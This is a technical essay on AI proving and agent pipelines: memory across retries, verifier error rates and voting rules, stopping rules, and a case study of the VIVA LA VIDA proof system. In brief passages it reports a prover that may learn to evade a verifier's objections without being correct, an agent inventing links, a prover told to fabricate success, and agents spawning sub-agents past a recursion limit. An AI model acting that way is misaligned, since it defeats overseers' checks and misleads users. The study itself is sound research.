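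Suppose a prover has a 10 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a reliable verifier recognises a correct proof. The probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Suppose instead that the program stores the idea behind the first attempt and every later attempt follows it. If the first attempt fails only when its idea can't work, the other nine attempts add nothing, and the overall chance of success stays at 10 percent.

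Most notes fall somewhere between helping the prover and steering it back to a bad approach. If they raise the chance of success on each of the nine later attempts to 15 percent, the total chance of success rises to 79 percent. If they lower the chance on each to 5 percent, the total falls to 43 percent.

Researchers have to run the fresh attempts because this formula usually overestimates how many theorems they solve. If half the theorems have a 20 percent chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is still 10 percent, but ten fresh attempts solve only 45 percent of the theorems. Notes also take tokens to write and read, so a comparison with equal token budgets would allow a few more fresh attempts.

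*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes a fair comparison between retrying with and without memory of earlier attempts, allowing up to ten attempts. It gives 12 models 81 tasks in which a coding agent must solve a large optimisation problem by a prescribed method that splits it into smaller problems. Both branches share the same first attempt. If that fails, one branch starts again from the original task. In the other, the model diagnoses the failure, and the next attempt receives the diagnosis and the old code.

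The diagnoses helped most in the early retries. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 67.9 percent of the tasks on its first attempt. After three attempts it had solved 92.6 percent with fresh starts and 100 percent with diagnoses, and after ten attempts it had solved 96.3 percent with fresh starts. Nine of the 12 models solved every task within ten attempts using fresh starts, and ten did so using diagnoses. The paper's headline figures show a larger gap, with 66 percent of retries succeeding after a diagnosis and 39 percent after a fresh start. But those figures give more weight to tasks that a model never solves, because each branch stops at its first success and an unsolved task counts as nine failed retries.

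Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, found a less certain benefit on real bugs in Python projects. They took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini and retried each one in five ways. A plain retry fixed 29.8 percent. The other four added the transcript of the failure, a lesson the model wrote, a digest of error messages that a program extracted, or both the lesson and the digest. These retries fixed 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points more, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

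Retrying with the lesson worked no better than retrying with the transcript it summarised, and it cost about 40 percent more than a plain retry. Whether a failure was fixed depended more on the bug than on the type of memory, and 63 of the 181 failures stayed unfixed in all five conditions.

Other comparisons with fresh attempts are no more favourable to memory. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models given their own failed program often wrote nearly the same program again. Written reflections made the next program less similar to the last, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model they still scored 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model they only matched fresh attempts, using 2.5 times as many output tokens. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) found no significant difference between repeated attempts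 with and without reflections (p = 0.45), though its test had only 51 examples and could have missed a moderate effect.

A program can also show the notes on some attempts and withhold them on others. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested this with Reflexion. On ALFWorld's household chores, agents whose reflections were withheld at random in a quarter of the later trials had an average success rate 7.1 points higher than agents that never saw them. But agents without memory also improved with more trials, in one case from 36 to 50 percent, and agents with reflections did not always keep an early lead.

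### Three systems that report gains

*ReTreVal* (HS, Shekar and colleagues, 2026), first released in January 2026, carries notes from one problem to the next. It also searches through a tree of partial solutions and uses tools such as an equation solver. When a check rejects an answer, the program switches to a different branch and passes on a label for the failure, such as "arithmetic error". The longer-term memory holds strategies, each with a confidence score that rises after a success and falls after a failure. A model rewrites an entry once it has gathered three experiences.

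ReTreVal, using the open model Qwen 2.5 32B, solved 85.8 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Without its memory, it solved 78.4 percent, about the same as Self-Refine (78.6 percent) and slightly more than a single pass (77.2 percent). On MMLU-Pro, the harder general-knowledge exam, ReTreVal scored 54.4 percent with memory and 48.2 percent without.

HS and colleagues did not test whether ReTreVal beats a vote among repeated answers that uses the same number of tokens. ReTreVal used about 8,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and a single pass used about 500, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among about 16 answers.

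Removing only the memory is a better test of what the notes add, and the gain of about seven points is large. However, the paper's counts do not agree. HS and colleagues report 37 MATH problems that only ReTreVal solved and 11 that only the single pass solved, a net gain of 26, but their totals differ by 43. I would want the experiment repeated before relying on the size of the gain.

**CoMem.** Shen and colleagues compared CoMem, which uses past cases to warn the solver of likely mistakes, with several other ways of using experience. DoT-Bank retrieves solutions to similar problems, and ParamMem adds reflections from a trained model to such solutions. The scores below are percentages for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs.

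| Method | MATH | HumanEval+ (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 79.4 | 81.2 | 41.0 | 82.4 | 43.1 |
| Reflexion | 86.5 | 84.9 | 50.4 | 92.6 | 73.3 |
| DoT-Bank | 90.2 | 88.1 | 53.9 | 92.6 | 73.5 |
| ParamMem | 93.8 | 93.7 | 56.4 | 93.6 | 83.5 |
| CoMem | 94.7 | 95.1 | 59.7 | 94.9 | 85.6 |

CoMem scored one to three points higher than ParamMem on each benchmark. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it tied ParamMem on HotpotQA and scored two points lower on MuSiQue. When Shen and colleagues trained CoMem on only 1,000 examples, it scored below ParamMem in all four comparisons they report.

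The table has no row for repeated fresh attempts, so CoMem hasn't passed the fair test either. Every method except the first can try again after feedback that an answer was wrong, and part of each gain must come from those extra tries. For example, on the 2024 AIME competition problems, one attempt solved 16.7 percent and CoMem solved 44.4 percent. Three independent attempts would solve 42 percent if every problem were equally hard. Because the problems vary in difficulty, the real figure would be lower, but only an experiment could show by how much.

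The results suggest that some forms of memory work better than others. One reason may be variety, since CoMem draws its warnings from different past cases. On MuSiQue, the overlap between ten sets of warnings (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.60 when the untrained model wrote them without past cases and 0.42 with CoMem. CoMem may therefore work partly by restoring some of the variety that fresh attempts already have.

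*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested whether lessons from success and failure have different effects. The tasks are everyday requests that may need ten or more tools, which the agent must find with a search function. After every 20 tasks, a model reviews the agent's work and updates two lists of at most ten lessons each, one from what went well and one from what went badly. A single task can contribute to both lists. GPT-5.5 worked through 720 tasks in each of four conditions.

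| Lessons shown | Needed tools found (%) | Correct tool calls (%) | Turns per task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 50.5 | 6.1 | 68.1 |
| From failure | 81.0 | 49.0 | 6.3 | 71.0 |
| From success | 78.7 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 72.2 |
| Both | 81.1 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 73.2 |

Lessons from failure made the agent search more widely, and those from success reduced wasted calls. One request was for a fact about the number 42, learning resources on diversity, and a sentence using the word "excellent". Without memory, the agent ran one broad search, found only a dictionary tool and invented plausible links for the resources. With both lists of lessons, it ran three separate searches and found a tool for each part.

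All three kinds of memory gave significantly more correct answers than no memory, but the differences among the three were not significant.

Each condition had one try per task, so extra tries cannot explain the gain. The study did not compare memory with a second fresh try, which would use some of the tokens the system spends on reviewing tasks and maintaining the lists. A second try would help only if something could pick the better of two answers, and the agent never learned which answers were correct. Memory may be more useful when the agent lacks this feedback than in a pipeline with a good verifier, where the program can keep trying until an attempt passes.

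### Notes that missed the cause

The clearest failure of memory within one problem comes from a puzzle game in *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that play by looking at the screen and clicking. In Bolt Unscrew, the player removes boards by moving the screws that hold them into empty holes. Moving a screw without freeing a board uses up one of the few spare holes. When no hole is left, the level is lost, but the game doesn't indicate this and only rejects every further move.

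The researchers took failed attempts on the hard levels, restarted each level, and let the agent try again for up to five minutes. They either cleared its memory of the failure, kept the full history, or replaced part of that history with a summary of the same size written by the agent. The comparison is fair because agents with and without memory each had one retry from the same board.

None of the 126 retries completed the level. In 79 percent of them, the agent ended in the same dead end as before. In the three-model part of the experiment, agents repeated the dead end in 12 of 18 retries with memory cleared, 16 of 18 with the full history and 15 of 18 with the summary.

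The summaries help to explain this. In all 24 that the researchers read, the agent attributed the failure to a problem with its clicks or its view of the screen. It never mentioned that the holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it told the next attempt to resume the failed one. The agent did not always have the evidence, because its records often stopped before the final moment of the dead end. But in several cases an earlier screenshot already showed the spare holes full.

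No retry succeeded under any condition, so the results can't show whether one kind of memory is slightly better than another. Each condition had 42 retries. If they were independent, zero successes is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7 percent. At that rate, at least one of ten fresh attempts would solve the level about half the time. Stronger models sometimes recover from these dead ends. In a longer session where it could also run code, GPT-6 Astra hit the same kind of dead end in its first five attempts at one hard level and cleared the level on the eighth.

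Similar failures occur in text-based tasks. *Honest Lying* (2026) calls a reflection "confabulated" if it omits the object the task is about. It calls an agent's memory "frozen" if at least half the reflections after the first nearly duplicate earlier ones.

### Notes that got worse with use

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied memories used across many problems. Their main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. They generated the puzzles from six families of rules. For example, one family changes only the largest object, and another changes only the objects inside a frame.

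GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. The researchers then had it update a set of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available, and retested it on the same 19. Its accuracy fell to about 54 percent. (The abstract gives 54 percent as the failure rate, but in the results it is the accuracy.) When the model instead wrote its lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

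The researchers also ran a version of the fair test on 33 puzzles, with ten runs in each condition.

| Memory | Average success per run | Puzzles solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass through the puzzles | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one pass, the average had barely changed, but the model could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles. With the average at 55.1 percent, it must have solved the other 22 in about 83 percent of runs. So the lessons made the model more consistent, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A benchmark that allows one attempt per problem would show almost no change, but a pipeline that keeps trying until a verifier accepts would fail on a third of the puzzles. The comparison somewhat favors the runs without memory, because the researchers had selected puzzles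 that the model could solve without it.

One harmful lesson was to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. On a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour, GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without this lesson and none right when it followed it.

Showing the model its failures led it to invent a strategy that fit none of the puzzles. In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers showed the model its failed attempts and their wrong outputs, expecting it to prune bad lessons. At the end, two of the five stored lessons told the solver to look for "glyph-like" objects made of strokes and to shift some of the strokes to "normalize the glyph". The researchers traced the idea to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs and erased the leftmost cell of a row. GPT-5.4 had mistaken this repeated bug for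 evidence of a rule and written detailed instructions for applying it.

### Why the results differ

In the optimisation tasks of Cheng and colleagues, diagnosing a failed attempt helped more when the cause of the failure was observable. A separate model read each solver's code and identified which part of the prescribed method it had broken. After such a rejection, the next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when it was given a diagnosis. Diagnoses helped far less when a solver followed the method but fell short of the best answer, where the only feedback was that the answer had to improve.

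Bolt Unscrew gives even less information, because a lost board looks like a missed click. Telling the agent that the board was lost raised the number of runs in which it restarted from 8 of 24 to 23 of 24, but none of those runs completed the level. The agent still could not identify which moves had caused the failure. Ye and colleagues cite an ALFWorld experiment in which failure signals extracted by a program replaced the model's own diagnosis. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0 to 86 percent.

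Even when the causes of failure are observable, memory isn't always worth using. In the bug-fixing experiment, every attempt could see the full test output, so a fresh attempt could learn most of what the notes would have contained. Notes should help more when the evidence takes a lot of work to obtain again, as when a long proof attempt shows that a promising lemma is false.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied how the model updated its lessons from earlier attempts on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Accuracy was 43.2 percent when the model could rewrite old lessons, 50.0 percent when it could only add new ones, and 70.0 percent when it could only add and couldn't see the old ones while writing. It was 76.6 percent when the model had the original solutions instead of lessons. The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step, but in these figures hiding the old lessons raised accuracy the most, which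 suggests that mistakes in early lessons carried over into later ones.

ReTreVal and the two-pool system both rewrite their lessons and report gains, so rewriting isn't always harmful. The two-pool system may have stopped before any decline set in, since it updated its lists only nine times before its last block of tasks. It also kept up to three pieces of evidence with each lesson. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four strong models manage their own notes over 400 steps, and all four improved before getting worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, which was still above its score without memory.

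**Memory works differently when it serves one problem than when it serves many.** Notes about one problem can help only from the second attempt on, so they are useful only if they work better than retrying without notes. They can also keep the agent stuck on one approach. Notes from other problems can improve the first attempt, which is why the two-pool system could raise accuracy without any retries. But a lesson from one kind of problem can mislead the agent on another, as the frame recipe did.

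Keeping the original records reduces that risk. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54 percent of tasks without memory and 90 percent when its prompt included summarised records of past runs. Three methods that distilled such records into general lessons reached 58 to 85 percent. Records of solved household chores transfer well because new chores resemble old ones. A hard theorem may resemble few solved ones, so a prover may have to rely mainly on its own failed attempts.

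## How does a pipeline know that an attempt has succeeded?

A pipeline that retries has to recognise a correct attempt. Sometimes an ordinary program, such as a proof checker or a test suite, can check this. Otherwise the pipeline has to rely on one language model's judgement or on the votes of several.

Any check can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and false acceptances do more damage in a loop that retries many times.

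### Checks that a program can run

A proof checker such as Lean's can determine whether a proof is correct, but not whether the formal statement matches the intended problem or, as Jiang and colleagues point out, whether the theorem is new. Misreadings of the intended problem can be common. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. Mathematicians judged 63 of its answers technically correct, but 50 of those answered a misreading of the question, often a trivial one. A proof checker would accept such an answer if the formal statement contained the same misreading.

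A test suite checks only the cases its writers thought of. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compares the original tests of HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, with a later, larger set of tests. The original tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a fixed suite misses a larger share of them, so a designer who upgrades the prover has to measure the verifier's error rate again.

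The checking code can also be faulty. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, dropped 35 tasks from one coding benchmark because its software counted skipped tests as passes. They also asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks. These programs rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. In the records they analysed, at least 88 percent of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless lookup. The model had not checked that a complete correct solution would pass.

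### A model that reads the text

For most proofs in ordinary prose, the verifier is a model that reads the proof and returns a verdict. Error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, cites one model with 33.6 percent false acceptances and 16.2 percent false rejections on competition-style mathematics. On another test, a specialised model had 2.0 percent false acceptances but rejected 39.2 percent of the correct answers.

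A verifier is stricter when it has to check a proof step by step. In Sun (2026), *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an agent has to write out each step in more detail and name every fact the step uses. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can state a specific error, and then it checks that error again. On 21 research-level proofs that experts had graded, an ordinary model judge caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The step-by-step agent caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones, mainly because it didn't know conventions that specialists leave unstated. With only 10 invalid proofs in the test, the agent's results are still compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to about 26 percent.

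*LeanSide* (2026) uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language, and it shows a similar pattern. It passed very few faulty proofs, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct ones as wrong and 4 as incomplete. In a retry loop, rejecting a quarter of the correct proofs raises the number of attempts by about a third.

### The retry sum

Suppose 2 percent of a prover's attempts are correct, and the verifier passes 90 percent of the correct ones and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 are correct and 180 of these pass. The other 9,800 are wrong and 98 of these pass. So the program accepts 278 attempts, or about one in 36, and only 65 percent of those are correct.

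Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes this as a rule about odds. If *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, β the share of correct attempts that pass and α the share of wrong attempts that pass, then

odds after acceptance = *p*/(1 − *p*) × β/α

Here the odds that a proof is correct start at 1 to 49, and the verifier's acceptance multiplies them by 90, giving 90 to 49, or 65 percent. The ratio β/α therefore matters more than β alone. A stricter verifier that passed only 45 percent of correct proofs and 0.1 percent of wrong ones would raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct to 90 percent, but the pipeline would need about 100 attempts per acceptance.

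A second verifier whose errors are independent of the first's multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 90 again. If both must pass a proof, about 99 percent of accepted answers are right, and the pipeline needs about 61 attempts for each acceptance. If the two make exactly the same mistakes, the share of right answers stays at 65 percent. If the second passes half of the wrong proofs that the first passed, the share is 77 percent.

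In the Erdős project, the agent's own verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these definitively and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Nobody graded the rejected answers, so the verifier's error rates are unknown. But if it passed 90 percent of the correct answers, it also passed about 22 percent of the wrong ones.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being correct. Suppose instead that 10 theorems in 100 have a 20 percent chance per attempt and the other 90 have none, which still averages 2 percent. With one attempt per theorem, 65 percent of the accepted answers are correct. If the program tries each theorem up to ten times and stops at the first acceptance, the share falls to 48 percent, and with up to 36 attempts it falls to 26 percent. This happens because the solvable theorems soon produce an acceptance, while each further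 attempt at the others is another chance to accept a wrong answer.

Real problems do differ this much in difficulty. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved competition problems in 27 percent of attempts on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 percent of them. They solved 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

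### Voting rules

When there are several verifiers, the gate needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, distinguish majority voting from pessimistic voting, which accepts an attempt only if the verifiers pass it unanimously, and optimistic voting, which accepts it if at least one verifier does. The comparison below assumes that the verifiers are independent and have the error rates used in the retry sum.

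| Rule | Correct attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed | Accepted answers that are right | Attempts per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 1% | 65% | 36 |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% | 99.4% | 61 |
| Two of three | 97% | 0.03% | 98.5% | 51 |
| Three of three | 73% | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 69 |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% | 41% | 20 |

On paper, two of three looks like a good compromise. However, language models share many of their mistakes, so these figures are too optimistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is φ, then *k* judges are worth about

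*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Where the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, not the 99.99 percent that independence would give. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better.

Using judges from several companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across two kinds of judge and across vendors.

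Voting can make acceptances less reliable. Iyengar worked out that it lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct when it raises the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On one set of mathematics problems, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine calls raised the pass rate of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a larger relative increase than the rise from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for correct answers. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. On graduate science questions, by contrast, voting with nine calls helped, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

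Nie and colleagues found that using extra calls to look for errors works better than using them to vote on a proof. In their system, OSVerify, one agent searches the whole proof and smaller pieces of it for possible errors. A validator then examines each one separately, and the system rejects the proof if the validator confirms a serious error. The researchers set each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5 percent of valid proofs. On research-level problems, a vote among 16 calls to gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9 percent of the invalid proofs, and OSVerify with the same model rejected 58.0 percent. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping, and OSVerify did better than voting at every token budget they tested.

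Still, a verifier that passes 42 percent of wrong proofs, rather than 1 percent, would leave only about 4 percent of accepted answers right in the retry calculation. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose weak models, and QED's 17 confirmed acceptances suggest that newer ones do better. Using frontier models, OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the errors, but the papers' main conclusions still held.

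### What an accepted answer costs, and when to stop

If one attempt costs *c*, including the check, each accepted answer costs on average *c* divided by the chance that an attempt passes. Each correct accepted answer costs on average *c*/(*p*β). Suppose a proof costs $1 to write and $0.20 to check. At the rates in the retry sum, an accepted proof costs $43 and a correct accepted one $67. Adding a second verifier that runs only on proofs the first has passed raises the cost of a correct accepted proof to $74.

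The second verifier seems expensive until someone has to read the results. Nie and colleagues show that the number of accepted proofs an expert reads per correct one is

1 + (1 − *p*)α / (*p*β)

This gives 1.54 readings per correct proof with one verifier and 1.01 with two. If a reading costs $100, adding the second verifier lowers the total cost of a correct proof from $221 to $175. It lowers the total cost whenever a reading costs more than about $14.

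The same quantities give a stopping rule. Let *V* be the value of a correct answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one that passes. Another attempt is worth making while

*p*βV − (1 − *p*)αL > *c*

Here *p* is the current estimate for this theorem, and it falls after each rejection because hopeless theorems produce more rejections than solvable ones. In the mixture above, where one theorem in ten is solvable, with *V* = $1,000, *L* = $500 and *c* = $1.20, the first attempt is worth $13.10. After six rejections, the next attempt is worth $0.92, less than it costs, so the program should stop. Two independent verifiers almost eliminate false acceptances and so justify about 16 attempts.

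The rule needs estimates of how many problems are solvable and how often the verifier errs. Iyengar obtains these from a small pilot on problems with known answers. A policy that stopped at the first acceptance reached about the same success with 5 to 25 percent less computation.

The rule also treats α as constant, which may be wrong in a pipeline with memory. A prover that reads the verifier's objections can learn to write proofs that avoid them without being correct. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a method that allows for any such adaptation. It compares the verifier's recent scores with its scores for wrong proposals in earlier, labelled runs, and turns the comparison into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 for a wrong proposal. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching an e-value of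 200. A program that allows 20 attempts and accepts only at 200 or above returns a wrong answer in at most 10 percent of runs.

This guarantee needs a lot of data. The e-value cannot exceed one plus the number of wrong proposals in the labelled runs at the same round, so a threshold of 200 requires at least 199 wrong proposals. Hegazy and colleagues loosen the threshold by calibrating it on the past runs. The new run must also resemble the past runs, which is hard to establish for an open problem. They tested the method on simulated data and protein design, not on proofs.

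Sometimes a slower and more reliable check is available, such as an expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a rule for when to use it, based on the probability *w* that the answer is right. If accepting a wrong answer is *a* times as bad as running the slower check, and rejecting a right one is *b* times as bad, the program should reject below *w* = 1/*b*, accept above *w* = 1 − 1/*a*, and use the slower check in between. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 5, it uses the slower check when *w* is between 0.2 and 0.95.

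When a pipeline must keep trying until an answer passes a strong check, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) gives a rule for which candidates to check. The program should send a candidate to the strong check only if its probability of being right is greater than the cost of the check divided by the expected cost of the whole search. For example, if an expert reading costs $100 and the whole search is expected to cost $1,000, the program should send the expert only proofs with more than a 10 percent chance of being right.

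### Verifiers that give no verdict

A verifier can also fail to reach a judgement because it lacks evidence, runs out of time or returns text that the program can't read. If a gate stores this abstention as a rejection, the record no longer shows that the attempt was never judged.

*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for checking financial answers. A model extracts the relevant figures, periods and units, and fixed rules check them. The gate accepts an answer only when every applicable check passes, rejects one only when it has established a violation, and otherwise abstains. On answers it could compare with official company filings, it made 596 decisions and accepted one wrong answer. On a harder set with less complete evidence, it decided on 81.2 percent of the answers, and 76.7 percent of those it accepted were right, compared with 56.4 percent for a model judge.

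Sun's step-by-step agent marks steps that it can neither verify nor refute as "open", but its final gate rejects any proof that still has an open step. A pipeline could instead send the proof and its open step to an expert. In the three valid proofs, the open step would often have needed only a sentence about a convention.

### Viva La Vida

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) gives the clearest record of what happens when a pipeline has no separate way to abstain. Its proof system, also called VIVA LA VIDA, worked on an open question about error-correcting codes. The question is what fraction of erasures the best binary code can survive when two parties exchange bits and an adversary erases some of them. Earlier work had found a code that survives 3/5 and proved that none survives 2/3.

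A prover agent, which can start further provers, writes an attempt. A coordinator agent checks only whether the attempt is presented as complete. If so, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three must approve. Another agent extracts lemmas from every attempt and every review and adds them to a library that later provers search. Xu and colleagues ran the system three times with different models as the prover, taking 186 hours and costing $5,694 in total.

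| Prover | Hours | Cost | Attempts judged by the coordinator | Attempts sent to the verifiers | Deepest chain of provers (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | $3,517 | 10 | 0 | within the limit |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | $1,947 | 12 | 10 | 108 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | $229 | 15 | 2 | 8 |

The verifiers accepted none of the 12 cases that reached them. In 10 of those cases acceptance was impossible, because the Claude verifier returned either no readable output (eight cases) or a service error (two cases). The program recorded each failure as "not approved", exactly as it would a mathematical objection, and under the unanimity rule one such entry blocks acceptance. The runs finished normally, and the operators received no warning.

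Counting a crash as a rejection keeps unchecked proofs out, and requiring unanimity protects against false acceptances. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they made the gate reject almost every time. In the retry calculation, two independent verifiers need about 61 attempts per acceptance. If one of them failed at random in 10 cases out of 12 and the program counted each failure as a rejection, the number would rise to about 370. Running the gate once on a known correct proof would probably have exposed the fault.

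In three cases the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that GPT-5.4 rejected. All three attempts gave the limit as exactly 2/3, and Gemini's verdict on one was "mathematically rigorous, complete". A pipeline with Gemini as its only verifier would have reported a solution three times. Only two cases had three working verifiers, so in at least one of the disputes GPT-5.4 raised the only mathematical objection.

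Xu and colleagues take this as evidence for using different models. It is suggestive, but no expert judged the three proofs, so GPT-5.4 could have been wrong. Gemini was also the prover for at least one of the three, so it was judging its own model's proof. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of getting a second opinion or of not letting a model grade its own work.

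**Lemmas from rejected proofs.** The library gained 93 lemmas during the runs, 24 of them from reviews. The extracting agent kept only statements that its source stated and proved. This rule works for proofs but not for reviews, where a statement may hold only within an argument against the proof. For example, one stored lemma says that balancing *p* with 1/2 − *p*/8 gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8. The arithmetic is right, but it was a reviewer's correction of a faulty proof, and a later prover would read it as an established fact about the problem. Other lemmas were true but useless, such as one stating that any *p* between 3/5 and 4/5 exceeds 3/5.

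The system did resist bad proofs. In eight attempts where the researchers had told the prover to invent an argument and claim success, the extracting agent took an average of 0.25 lemmas per attempt, compared with 3.82 from genuine attempts. The designers had guarded against the prover's mistakes but had not considered that the reviews could also introduce bad lemmas.

Later provers did see these lemmas. The library gave provers 1,469 answers, and 174 of those answers cited at least one lemma from a review. Of those 174, 168 went to the GPT-5.4 run, although none of that run's own attempts had reached the verifiers. The three runs shared a library, so material from one run's rejected proofs had reached another run.

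These counts measure where lemmas came from and who saw them, not whether they did harm. Ten of the reviews were technical failures and three were approvals, although Xu and colleagues describe every review as a refutation, so a few of the 24 lemmas may come from a review that approved the proof. The other 69 lemmas came from attempts that no gate had accepted either.

The program was supposed to enforce a recursion limit by stopping provers from starting further provers below depth 5. The limit held with GPT-5.4, but chains reached depth 8 with Claude and 108 with Gemini, and the output again did not show the failure. A limit in code is dependable only if every code path enforces it, and the designers had developed theirs on one path.

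Xu and colleagues propose several repairs. The gate should store abstention separately from rejection and raise an error when a verdict is missing. The simplest fix for the library is to stop extracting lemmas from reviews, though this would also lose any real mathematics the reviews contain. Alternatively, the program could label each lemma from a review with its origin, for example "established while refuting attempt 12", and show the label to any prover that retrieves it. When the verifiers reject an attempt, the program could mark its lemmas as provisional, using links between items that the system already stores. Another filter could remove lemmas that are true but trivial.

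They haven't tested these repairs, and their evidence comes from three runs on one problem with one set of prompts. To find out whether the lemmas did harm, they would have to withhold them from some provers and compare those provers' later attempts with the others'.

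## How do the parts work together on a hard proof?

VIVA LA VIDA failed largely because its gate depended on three language models returning readable verdicts. A pipeline can avoid that problem when an ordinary program can check its proofs. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) is such a pipeline for security proofs in cryptography. A program controls the search and records dead ends for later agents, while separate agents split the theorem and prove the pieces.

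### Proofs that a computer checks

In Lean and similar proof assistants, the prover writes a proof script, a list of commands called tactics, and the assistant shows the new proof state after each one. If the goal is "*A* and *B*", a tactic can split it into two goals, *A* and *B*. If a tactic doesn't apply, the assistant rejects it and the state stays the same. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

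ShannonProver uses EasyCrypt, which the EasyCrypt website describes as a toolset for reasoning about probabilistic computations that include an attacker's code. Proofs in this field treat security as a game. An attacker might submit two messages, receive the encryption of one and guess which it was. The proof moves from the real game, G₀, through a series of altered games to a last one, Gₙ, in which what the attacker sees doesn't depend on the message. If the chance of a right guess changes by at most εᵢ between Gᵢ₋₁ and Gᵢ, then

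chance of a right guess in G₀ ≤ 1/2 + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The proof therefore breaks into lemmas, smaller theorems that the main proof can cite. Ma and colleagues sort them into three kinds. Procedural lemmas state what a piece of code does, and game-hop lemmas relate one game to the next. Invariant lemmas require the prover to find a property that stays true throughout a computation. In a loop that encrypts a message block by block, one such property is that the ciphertext so far, followed by the encryption of the remaining blocks, equals the encryption of the whole message.

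EasyCrypt can pass simple logical goals to automatic solvers, according to the EasyCrypt manual, but a person or agent still has to choose the steps that lead to those goals. EasyCrypt accepts only valid steps, though a valid step may not help the proof. In one test, an agent working directly with EasyCrypt found the right lemma, that two versions of a procedure behave alike. It then used a tactic that replaces every call to a procedure with the procedure's code. EasyCrypt accepted the tactic, but the lemma applies only to calls, so the agent could no longer use it. The agent spent 35 minutes on the resulting dead end.

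### Help with the mechanical work

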